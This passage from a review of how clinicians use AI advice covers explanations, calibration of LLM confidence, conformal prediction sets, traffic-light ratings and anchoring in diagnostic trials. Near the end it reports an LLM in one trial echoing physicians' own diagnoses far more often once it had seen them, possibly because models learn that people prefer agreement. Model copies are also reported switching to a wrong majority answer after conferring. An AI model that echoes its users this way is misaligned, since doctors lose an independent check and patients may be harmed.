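When the diagnosis was right, the radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons followed it 90.8% of the time if the reasons were correct and 94.0% if they contained errors. If they had relied on the reasons to judge the diagnosis, the errors should have put some of them off. When the diagnosis was wrong, they followed it 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasons, about the same as the 25.0% and 30.6% for short answers with correct and incorrect explanations. The list of five options misled the radiologists most often. When its first choice was wrong, they followed it 63 to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list looks complete, so physicians stop thinking of other options.

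Having the model reason before it answers is worthwhile because its answers improve. Many current models already do this without being asked, so a doctor who asks for the reasoning steps today would probably gain less than these radiologists did.

Showing the model's searches and calculations alongside its reasoning makes the reasoning even more appealing. In June 2025, Yan and colleagues had three physicians compare o3's reasoning with and without search and calculation tools on 315 cases. The physicians preferred the version with tools in 84% of cases and were more willing to adopt its final answers, but some of the answers they ranked highest were wrong. Because they ranked answers without making their own decisions, the study measured how persuasive o3 was, not whether it improved their judgement.

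### When an explanation makes checking easier

A small study of sleep recordings had a more encouraging result. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight professionals to mark arousals, brief disturbances of sleep that help doctors diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea. Each worked through about 12 hours of recordings, by hand or with AI help. One version of the AI showed only its marks, while a transparent version also showed how confident it was and which signals had contributed to each mark. The professionals had AI help either from the start or only when reviewing their own finished work.

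Transparent AI assistance at the review stage improved median accuracy on single events by about 30% compared with assistance that showed only the marks, but it also took longer. Seven of the eight participants said they would adopt the system with minor or no changes.

The explanations showed up to ten signals over the 60 seconds around each suspected arousal, so a scorer could look at the same stretch of the recording and judge whether the brain waves had really changed. The heat maps in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment required much more interpretation. According to research from outside medicine cited in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026), explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking the advice easier than blindly accepting it. This may account for the difference between the two studies.

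There are reasons for caution besides the small number of scorers. The 30% figure measures agreement with the clinical standard used to train the AI, so a scorer who moved towards the AI's marks would often appear to improve. The transparent version also changed several things at once, so the benefit may have come from the confidence figures. Finally, the display showed only signals that counted in favour of an arousal, and scorers had to find any evidence against one without help.

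Explanations have had mixed effects across medicine. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Thirteen measured how explanations affected performance, which improved in five, did not change in six, and got worse in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice, but in two others they lowered trust in wrong advice.

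A count like this gives a small study the same weight as a large one, and it combines quite different explanations. It also provides little evidence about LLM assistants, because only three of the 45 studies used LLMs. Only two of the 45 took place in real clinics, and 36 concerned diagnosis. Jackson and colleagues recommend that researchers measure clinicians' trust, decisions and accuracy together, which only five of the studies had done.

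The kind of explanation may account for some of the disagreement. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of image-reading software. In several studies, explanations that used similar cases or clinical signs were associated with better decisions as well as better opinions of the software. Heat maps and feature weights more often improved only the opinions. One possible reason is that doctors find it easier to compare two skin lesions than to interpret a coloured patch. But Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence fragile, and they rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, which would include the sleep study.

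### Do clinicians need explanations at all?

Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors often do not need an explanation of how an AI system works. He compared opaque AI to aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Theories about how treatments work have often turned out to be wrong, so he would rather rely on careful tests of accuracy. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma similarly argued in 2021 that a doctor can be justified in believing an opaque system's result if the process behind it is reliable. Evidence of reliability includes tests of the software, its behaviour when conditions change, its record in use, and expert knowledge of the field. They added that a reliable result does not settle what the doctor should do for the patient.

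Jabbour and colleagues' experiment supports this view in one respect. The clinicians failed to spot the biased models from the heat maps, but a hospital that tested the pneumonia model separately on patients over 80 would have found the false alarms. Jabbour recommends looking for bias before a model goes into use.

The argument works better for AI systems that read medical images than for LLM assistants, which are asked questions too varied to test fully. Even when a system has good test results, the doctor has to decide whether this patient is one of the exceptions. A doctor who knows that a system is right for 90% of a hospital's patients can't tell from that figure which tenth of its answers are wrong.

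Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam called explanations of single decisions a "false hope" in 2021. They argued that current methods can give a rough idea of how a model works in general but cannot show that a particular decision is sound. For example, a heat map may highlight the part of an X-ray where pneumonia appears without showing whether the model reacted to the infection, the edge of the heart or some detail that no radiologist would consider. People tend to assume the most favourable answer. Like London, the three recommend thorough testing instead.

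The experiments largely support their criticism. Heat maps did not expose the biased models, lay people followed GPT-4V's reasons even when the network was wrong, and radiologists accepted correct diagnoses about as often with faulty reasons as with sound ones. (Ghassemi also worked on Xu and colleagues' study.) But the criticism concerns explanations that nobody can check. The sleep scorers could compare each explanation with the recording, and a doctor can ask a patient whether she has asthma.

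Cynthia Rudin draws a different conclusion from the same weakness. She argued in 2019 that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model would be the model itself. In her view, developers should therefore use readable models for high-stakes decisions, and these are often as accurate as opaque ones for data in tables, such as age and laboratory values. Her group helped develop 2HELPS2B.

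None of the experiments with clinicians described here compared a readable model with an opaque one, but a 2021 study of lay people gives reason to doubt that readability helps users catch a model's mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had participants estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because they had more information to process. In the pneumonia example, the asthma problem was found by researchers who had time to study the whole model. Readable models may therefore be more useful to people who test a system before it goes into use than to a doctor with a patient waiting. Rudin's proposal also offers little help with LLM assistants, because nobody can read billions of weights.

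Others say that reliability is not enough because clinicians and patients must be able to contest advice. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients should be able to challenge an AI diagnosis on four grounds: the data it used, its possible biases, its performance, and how the work was divided between the system and the staff. Most of this is general information about the system, which a hospital can provide without explaining how the model reached a single result. People in hospitals also seem to care more about human review than about other forms of transparency. In Bjelogrlic and colleagues' workshops with staff, students and patients at Geneva University Hospitals, 84% of participants rated human review of automated decisions as critical, the highest share for any form of transparency. A short briefing on explanation methods did not substantially change what participants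 asked for.

Clinicians do need reasons to contest a particular recommendation, though. If o3 had recommended verapamil without mentioning asthma, a doctor who knew that the asthma diagnosis was an old mistake could not have seen that the recommendation depended on it. If the doctor can see the reason, they can correct it and reconsider adenosine. The experiments show that people often fail to use reasons in this way, but not that they would do better without them.

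The doctor also has to answer to the patient. After confirming the asthma and reading the guideline, the doctor can explain the choice of verapamil as their own judgement. They should not present o3's text as an account of how the software reached its answer, because that account may be untrue. The experiments described here measured accuracy, reliance and trust, not whether explanations help doctors give patients better answers.

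## Showing how sure and how reliable the machine is

A confidence figure gives the chance that a particular piece of advice is right, unlike an explanation or an overall accuracy rate, so a doctor could use it to find the answers that most need checking. Showing 60% beside some answers and 98% beside others would help, provided that the answers marked 60% are wrong more often.

### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. The table shows an invented system that names skin conditions from photographs of 1,000 patients, 800 with lighter skin and 200 with darker skin.

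| Stated confidence | Right, all patients | Right, lighter skin | Right, darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 380 of 400 (95%) | 312 of 320 (97.5%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| 80% | 320 of 400 (80%) | 268 of 320 (84%) | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| 60% | 120 of 200 (60%) | 104 of 160 (65%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Across all patients, the calibration is perfect. But for patients with darker skin, 15% of the answers marked 95% certain are wrong, three times the expected 5%. This doesn't show up in the overall figures because the system is slightly underconfident for the larger group, and the two errors cancel out. A hospital has to check each group separately to find the problem.

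Researchers often summarise calibration as the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, measure the gap between confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. For all patients in the table, the error is zero. For those with darker skin, it is

(80 × 10 + 80 × 15 + 40 × 20) / 200 = 14 percentage points.

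Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, measured this error for six LLMs on 2,000 exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Averaged over the models, it ranged from 4.1 points for questions about skin to 14.1 points for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. An overall average hides these differences between groups of questions, just as it would hide differences between groups of patients.

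A calibration error of 10 points can come from overconfidence or underconfidence. Boie and colleagues write that it means at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten, which is true of a system that always reports 100% confidence and is right 90% of the time. A system that always reports 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time has the same calibration error because it is underconfident.

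Even perfect calibration may not help a doctor find mistakes. If a system is right 90% of the time and gives every answer 90% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but the doctor can't tell from the confidence figure which answers to check. To be useful for this, the figure must tend to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

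### Where an LLM's confidence figure comes from

Software can get a confidence figure for an LLM's answer in four main ways. It can read the probabilities the model calculated for its own words, prompt the model to rate its confidence, ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree, or compare answers from different models.

Two studies tested these methods on questions from the US medical licensing exam. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models in 2024, including GPT-4o. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B.

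| Source of the figure | Models | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | GPT-4o | 0.87 |
| The model's own statement | GPT-4o | 0.70 |
| Agreement among five separate answers | Each of the three open models | 0.74–0.78 |
| Agreement between two different models | Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B | 0.63–0.70 |
| Agreement among three copies of a model after they conferred | Each of the three open models | 0.54–0.57 |

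The rows are only roughly comparable because the models differ. The figure for two different models may also be too low, because Nguyen and colleagues used agreement between the two models to predict mistakes in answers from another, longer procedure.

**Word probabilities.** An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, so that letter's probability is a natural measure of confidence. GPT-4o was right 98% of the time when this probability was above the best cut-off and 66% of the time when it was below.

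Doctors' questions rarely have multiple-choice answers, though. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that wrongly diagnosed anticholinergic toxicity, a kind of drug poisoning. The first of the name's five tokens, "Ant", had a low probability, but once that was written the other four were almost certain, so the average probability was a reassuring 0.754. Some companies also don't release these probabilities, so Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini.

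A doctor can ask an LLM how sure it is, but models tend to report high confidence whether they are right or wrong. For each of the nine models Bentegeac and colleagues tested, the typical stated confidence was between 90 and 100 out of 100. *Performance of the Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4o rated its confidence at 8 or more out of 10 for 67 of its 71 wrong answers on a Chinese nursing exam. Newer models' stated confidence matches their accuracy more closely. In Boie and colleagues' study, the calibration error was 12.7 points for GPT-4o, but 6.3 for GPT-5 and 6.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both of which have since been replaced by newer models. High accuracy does not guarantee good calibration. Gemini 2.5 was almost as accurate as GPT-5 but had an error of 9.4 points.

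The advantage of word probabilities over the model's own stated confidence may not hold for every kind of question. *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (2026) cites a 2023 study of general questions in which the stated confidence of ChatGPT and GPT-4 was better calibrated than their word probabilities.

**Agreement across repeated answers.** Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree works with any model, but it takes more computation because the model has to answer several times. It also measures only how consistent the model is. Ren and colleagues describe a patient who reports only a fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, yet a model may answer "flu" every time because flu is so common in its training data.

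Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answer each question on a hard science test 50 times. For 77% of the questions, at least 80% of its answers agreed, but the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those questions.

**Agreement between models.** *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) argues that a second model may catch a mistake that the first would keep repeating if asked again. In *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025), diagnoses on which GPT-4 and Claude 3 (both now old models) agreed were right 91.3% of the time on one set of cases and 77.6% on another.

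Agreement between models is much weaker evidence that an answer is right once they have seen each other's reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues had three copies of a model answer separately in the roles of different specialists, then read a joint summary and answer again. When one copy had the right answer and the other two agreed on a wrong one, the correct copy switched to the wrong answer in 59 to 72% of cases. On the US exam questions, unanimous final answers were right 81 to 94% of the time if the copies had agreed from the start, but only 58 to 63% of the time if one had disagreed at first. Software that consults several models should therefore base its confidence figure on their first answers.

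Ren and colleagues compared 27 versions of the first three methods on open-ended diagnosis, using GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1. None worked reliably on all three sets of cases. They also point out that a diagnosis can be correct but premature. For example, stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever fit appendicitis, but also a stomach infection.

MedConf looks up the typical symptoms of the proposed diagnosis and marks each as present, contradicted or not yet mentioned. An LLM then turns these marks into a score. In one example, appendicitis scores only 30 out of 100 because decisive symptoms are missing. MedConf did better than existing methods in its developers' tests, and a doctor could use its list of missing symptoms to decide what to ask next.

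### A set of diagnoses, or no advice

Conformal prediction replaces the single figure with a set of diagnoses that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It needs a model that gives a probability to every diagnosis on a fixed list:

1. The hospital takes 99 past patients with known diagnoses and records the probability that the model gave to each patient's true diagnosis.
2. It ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 90th as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.15.
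3. For a new patient, the software shows every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the new patient resembles the past ones, the probability the model gives to their true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being in the top 90, which puts the diagnosis in the set. Suppose the model gives appendicitis 0.55, a stomach infection 0.25 and a urinary infection 0.12, and only the first two rank in the top 90. The doctor sees those two. If the model instead gives a stomach infection 0.93, the doctor sees only that. The method works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but poor probabilities make the sets longer.

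The 90% is again an average. If a fifth of patients have darker skin, the sets could contain the right diagnosis for 78% of them and 93% of patients with lighter skin, and the overall rate would still be 90%. A hospital can set a separate cut-off for each group if it has enough past patients in each. The guarantee also fails when new patients differ from past ones, for example when a new virus spreads. Such sets are harder to build for LLM assistants, which usually answer in free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of diagnoses.

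In a 2024 experiment outside medicine, Jesse Cresswell and colleagues found that people were more accurate with conformal sets, which list more possible answers when the model is less sure, than with fixed-size sets that contained the right answer equally often. Doctors may react differently. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, a list of five diagnoses often misled radiologists when the first one was wrong, although the list always had five, however sure the model was.

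Software can also withhold advice when confidence is low. In the skin example, withholding the answers marked 60% confident removes 80 wrong answers and 120 right ones, and lowers the error rate of the remaining answers from 18% to 12.5%. The remaining answers are still wrong for 25% of patients with darker skin, compared with 9% of other patients.

Nguyen and colleagues' results show a similar trade-off. Qwen3-32B got 16.7% of the US exam questions wrong. Withholding the fifth of its answers with the least initial agreement lowered the error rate among the remaining answers to 10.2%. Per 1,000 questions, this removed about 85 wrong answers and 115 right ones. Withholding answers based on agreement after the copies had conferred lowered the error rate only to 15.5%.

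Withholding advice helps patients only if doctors do better without it in those cases. Qwen3-32B was right on about 57% of the questions where it would have withheld its answer, so a doctor who would get only 40% of them right alone might be better off seeing its answers with a warning. Models also differ in when they withhold a decision. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), three models had to choose between deciding, asking for more information and deferring to a clinician. Given the same information, pairs of models made different choices in 33.5% to 61.5% of cases.

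### Stating how often the system is right

A hospital could also tell doctors how often a system has been right. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested this with 272 US adults recruited online. The participants, who were not clinicians, did a non-medical task. They judged whether each of 40 people in California earned more than $80,000 a year, using details such as age, education and working hours. The AI was correct for 32 of the 40, and participants learned after each judgement whether they had been right.

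| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the AI's overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy, and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the group without AI. The overall accuracy was the same for every prediction, so it gave participants no reason to trust one prediction more than another. To find the accuracy for similar people, the researchers trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by asking a series of simple questions, to predict where the AI would make mistakes. People on the same branch counted as similar, and participants saw how often the AI had been right about those people.

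In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) apply these results to physicians. They argue for showing a system's performance on similar past cases and call this especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The original data do not support such a strong claim, because people who saw the AI's plain confidence did just as well.

The effect also depended on whether the figure was misleading. The researchers had chosen eight wrong AI predictions, four with a low figure and four with a high one. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who saw the accuracy for similar people had 45% lower odds of following a wrong prediction when the figure was low, but 88% higher odds when it was high. Seeing plain confidence lowered the odds by 39% when the figure was low and nearly tripled them when it was high. The differences between the two formats were not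 statistically significant.

Clinicians may react differently from these participants. Chen and Liu found that feedback about past performance did not significantly improve clinicians' decisions with AI. The clinicians did better with AI than without it, but worse than the AI by itself, because they didn't follow its advice often enough.

### A traffic light for each recommendation

Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a confidence rating with physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial posted in June 2026. Their earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, found that wrong LLM advice lowered physicians' diagnostic scores. In the new trial, 72 physicians trained in using AI worked through six written patient cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1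 recommendation for each. The researchers had planted a clinically significant error in three of the six recommendations.

The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each recommendation, a percentage and a colored light. The percentage was the average confidence of three LLMs in the recommendation. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, these were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the three was rating its own advice. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's accuracy on the tests, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

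Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning, including the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. The group with the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit is probably real but could be quite small.

This group received both the accuracy figure and the lights, so the trial cannot separate their effects. Behzad and colleagues' results suggest that the lights mattered more. The 7.6-point gain also covers all six cases together, so it does not show how much came from rejecting wrong advice and how much from using correct advice better.

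The colours could confuse doctors. If ChatGPT's accuracy on the tests were 90%, a recommendation with an average rating of 85% would get a red light, even though the raters thought it very likely to be right.

### When the rating models share the error

The planted errors made the raters' task easier than it would be in practice. GPT-5.1 was judging mistakes that the researchers had added to its advice. In a clinic, it would have to judge its own mistakes, and the flaw in its knowledge that caused a mistake could also lead it to approve the result. The other two raters would help only if they did not share that flaw.

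Suppose that 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and that each of three raters misses 20% of the wrong ones. If the raters' misses are independent, all three miss only 0.2³ = 0.8% of the errors, or about one recommendation. If they all miss the same ones, 20 wrong recommendations go undetected.

Real models fall between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer, especially if they came from the same company or were both accurate overall. Replacing the raters with more accurate models could therefore make the remaining errors more alike.

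In *A Semi-Automated Annotation Workflow for Paediatric Histopathology Reports Using Small Language Models* (2026), two small models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, extracted 3,600 items of information from children's pathology reports. Both were right on 64% of the items and gave the same wrong answer on 14%, so when they agreed, they were wrong about 18% of the time.

Adding more models may not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

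An error that the raters share is especially dangerous because it gets a high rating. In Behzad and colleagues' experiment, people were more likely to follow a wrong prediction when the figure beside it was high. A traffic light could therefore make doctors more likely to accept the errors that the raters miss, even as it helps them catch the others. Researchers could find out how often this happens by repeating the trial with mistakes that the model made on its own and reporting which colour each one received.

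Raters could also check advice against outside evidence, such as the current guideline and the patient's record. A rater that looked up adenosine could find the warning about asthma even if all three models had missed it. But a rater that consulted the 2008 sepsis guideline could still approve starch.

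## Who speaks first, and what form the advice takes

The timing and form of the advice also affect how a doctor uses it. A 2024 trial drew attention to both because its physicians gained almost nothing from access to a model that scored far higher than they did.

In that trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. One group could use GPT-4 through the ordinary ChatGPT interface as well as their usual references, and the other had only the references. For each case, the physicians listed possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose a final diagnosis, and proposed up to three next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had refined, had a median score of 92%.

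The physicians had no training in how to question the model, which may have lowered their scores. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4. Each case was worth 19 points, 15 for the list of diagnoses and the evidence and four for the final diagnosis and next steps. A physician who knew the answer but wrote little would have lost points, whereas GPT-4 can write a full list in seconds.

### A second opinion on the same cases

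Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same cases and scoring to test a more structured exchange. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had customised only with written instructions. The clinician and the AI were supposed to assess each case separately. The software then offered a table showing who had proposed each diagnosis, where the two agreed or disagreed, and the points for and against each diagnosis. The clinician could discuss the case further with the AI before submitting a final answer.

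Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's assessment before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using ordinary references, then pasted the case and their answers into the software, after which they could revise those answers.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians before seeing the AI's assessment | 75% |
| Clinicians who saw it second | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw it first | 85% |
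| AI alone | 87% |

The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which is probably the median of 89.5%, rounded. The clinicians' scores are averages, so the fair comparison is the AI's average of 87%, based on 30 of its answers. Neither group of clinicians scored significantly differently from the AI alone.

No separate group worked without AI. The 75% comes from the first answers of the 43 physicians who saw the AI's assessment second, so their 7-point gain includes any improvement they would have made by reviewing the case again without AI.

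The 3-point difference between the two groups could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points or more. However, the physicians who saw the AI's assessment first scored 8.9 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which are the parts of the score that matter most for a patient.

Seeing the AI's assessment sometimes lowered physicians' scores. Among physicians who saw it after giving their own, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases but fell in 12, or 8%. In 11 of those 12, the physician lost one of the four points. We can't calculate the same figure for physicians who saw the AI's assessment first, because they gave no answers before seeing it.

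Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the improvement since the 2024 trial, because GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials. But none of their physicians used ordinary ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from the design rather than other changes. In the earlier trial, 32% of the physicians had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one, where a facilitator also showed participants how to paste in the whole case. The table comparing the two assessments may have contributed little, since it was optional for the physicians who saw the AI's assessment first, and they did at least as well as the others.

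### Anchoring in both directions

Anchoring means being pulled towards the first answer one sees. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, measured it in 19 veterinary radiologists who checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after recording their own answers. The software put a red triangle beside a finding when its confidence reached 60%.

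Radiologists who saw the AI output from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the cut-off (AI confidence of 55 to 59%) and 48% of those just above it (60 to 65%). Radiologists who answered before seeing the output reported 25% and 40%. They hardly ever changed an answer afterwards, so their 15-point increase must mostly reflect real differences between the findings. The increase was 13 points larger in the first group, which roughly measures how much the triangle influenced that group.

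This tendency to agree with the AI was almost absent for findings that needed immediate care. It also made little difference to overall accuracy. Those who saw the AI's output from the start were 91% accurate and the others 90%, compared with 94% for the AI alone. Agreeing with the AI more often improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong.

Doctors can be anchored by their own first answer as well as by the AI's. Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice revised only 5% of the answers that differed from it, and they rated the advice as less useful. Fogliato and colleagues point to earlier research showing that people find it hard to reverse a decision they have already made.

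An AI can also anchor on the doctor's answers. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the physicians who answered first gave the AI the case and their own answers together. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers. The researchers took 29 cases from each group and counted how often the AI's list of five diagnoses included all three of the physician's first diagnoses. This happened in 48% of cases when the AI had seen the physician's diagnoses and 3% when it had seen only the case. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

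The researchers planned this analysis only after noticing the pattern in the transcripts, and the sample covers just two of the six cases. Still, a gap in diagnoses this large is unlikely to be due to chance. One possible cause is that developers train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

This kind of anchoring makes a second opinion less valuable. Suppose the clinician from the section on measurement, who is right 75% of the time, works with an AI that is right 90% of the time and makes independent errors. In 1,000 cases, the AI contradicts 225 of the clinician's 250 mistakes, and when the two agree, they are right 96% of the time. If the AI instead repeats the clinician's answer in a random half of the cases, it contradicts only about 112 of the mistakes, and when the two agree, they are right only 84% of the time. The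 clinician cannot tell which agreements are copied and which are independent.

Withholding the doctor's answer from the model would solve the problem, though telling the model to ignore it did not. Software can send the model the case alone, save its assessment, and only then compare it with the doctor's. This is harder when the model reads a patient's notes, which usually contain other doctors' opinions.

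### What each form of advice asks of the doctor

Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, based one of their test cases on a 44-year-old woman with a lung transplant who has pneumonia and sepsis. Her kidneys are working poorly and she has a severe penicillin allergy. Suppose her doctor has to replace the antibiotic vancomycin. Software could help in at least five ways:

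| Form | What the doctor might see | What the doctor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | "Give linezolid" | Accept or reject it |
| List of options | Linezolid, ceftaroline, daptomycin | Choose one and consider what is missing |
| Evidence for and against | How well each drug works in the lungs and how safe it is for the kidneys | Weigh the evidence and draw a conclusion |
| Critique | A warning, after the doctor orders daptomycin, that it is inactivated in the lungs | Make a plan, then defend or change it |
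| Conversation | Answers to the doctor's questions | Know what to ask and read the replies |

A single recommendation takes the least time, but a doctor who doubts it has to think of alternatives. A list supplies some alternatives, though it can also discourage the doctor from thinking of others, as Spitzer and colleagues suggest happened in their experiment.

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, a 2023 study of software that recommends sepsis treatment, found that the clinicians who considered the software most useful treated its recommendations as one more piece of evidence alongside their own assessment.

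**Critique.** Researchers have been building software that criticises a doctor's plan since at least 1983, when Curtis Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe, the developer of MYCIN, adapted a treatment-advice program to do this. The software interrupts only when it finds a problem, and the doctor still has to do the initial thinking. Software used in Kenyan clinics, described in a later section, works this way. But a doctor may take silence as approval. The doctor's plan may also anchor an LLM's assessment unless the LLM assesses the case before reading the plan.

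**Conversation.** The 12 clinicians in Rahdari and colleagues' study mostly used chat to look things up, although a doctor can in principle get any of the other forms of advice by asking for it. They asked for facts such as doses and contraindications in 86% of observed encounters, and they skimmed the reply in 70%. One stopped reading as soon as the vancomycin dose appeared and ignored the alternative treatments below it. In Everett and colleagues' trial, a third of the physicians who answered first had no further conversation with the AI after submitting the case and their answers.

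In Rahdari and colleagues' study, five of the 12 clinicians had to write a referral note to a specialist, with a case summary and a question, and then give the note to the model. They were more critical of its advice than a separate group who had used the chat freely. They checked whether the reply addressed the patient's main problem and objected when its steps were in the wrong order. One complained that giving the patient oxygen should have come first. The study did not measure whether these clinicians made better decisions.

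### Evidence without a verdict

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a more radical change in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). He argued that software usually recommends an answer and then gives reasons for it, which leaves the user to react to the recommendation. In his alternative, evaluative AI, the user chooses which possibilities to examine and the software gives the evidence for and against each. It may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it doesn't have to recommend one.

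One way to calculate such evidence is the weight of evidence, which compares how common a finding is with and without the diagnosis:

weight = log₂ [P(finding | diagnosis) / P(finding | no diagnosis)]

Suppose an irregular pattern of pigment appears in 60% of melanomas and 15% of harmless moles. Its weight as evidence for melanoma is log₂(0.60 / 0.15) = +2. If a symmetrical shape appears in 20% of melanomas and 40% of harmless moles, its weight is −1. If the findings are independent within each group, the weights for a mole with both add up to +1, which doubles the odds of melanoma. If one in ten moles examined is a melanoma, the two findings raise the odds from 1:9 to 2:9, or a probability of 18%. A doctor who sees the separate weights can disregard the pigment if the photograph is blurred. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that shows this kind of evidence for different skin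 cancer diagnoses.

Experiments on evaluative AI have had mixed results. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, found that people given weights of evidence made more accurate decisions than people given a recommendation. They also relied less on the AI, but rejected slightly more correct advice. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), giving people evidence for and against did not improve their decisions and slowed them down, and many participants read the evidence only superficially. The approach depends on people weighing the evidence themselves, but *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that they may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation.

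Five clinicians in Rahdari and colleagues' study reviewed 14 ways of presenting an antibiotic decision. They liked tables and side-by-side cards that showed all the relevant factors at once, and disliked designs that hid details behind clicks or zooming. But they also wanted a clear answer. "I don't know what to do with a 63% confidence," one said. The most popular design gave each drug a score, with 99 for linezolid, which comes close to recommending it. These were preferences, and a design that clinicians like may not help them decide well.

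### More confidence, but not clearly more accuracy

Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested AICare, a system that combines several of these forms. It predicts the risk of death within a year for patients on dialysis, or of premature birth for women expecting twins or more. It charts how the predicted risk has changed over time, lists the test results that most affected it, and adds a summary written by a DeepSeek LLM. Sixteen clinicians, 13 in nephrology and three in obstetrics, each assessed five patients with AICare and five from ordinary records.

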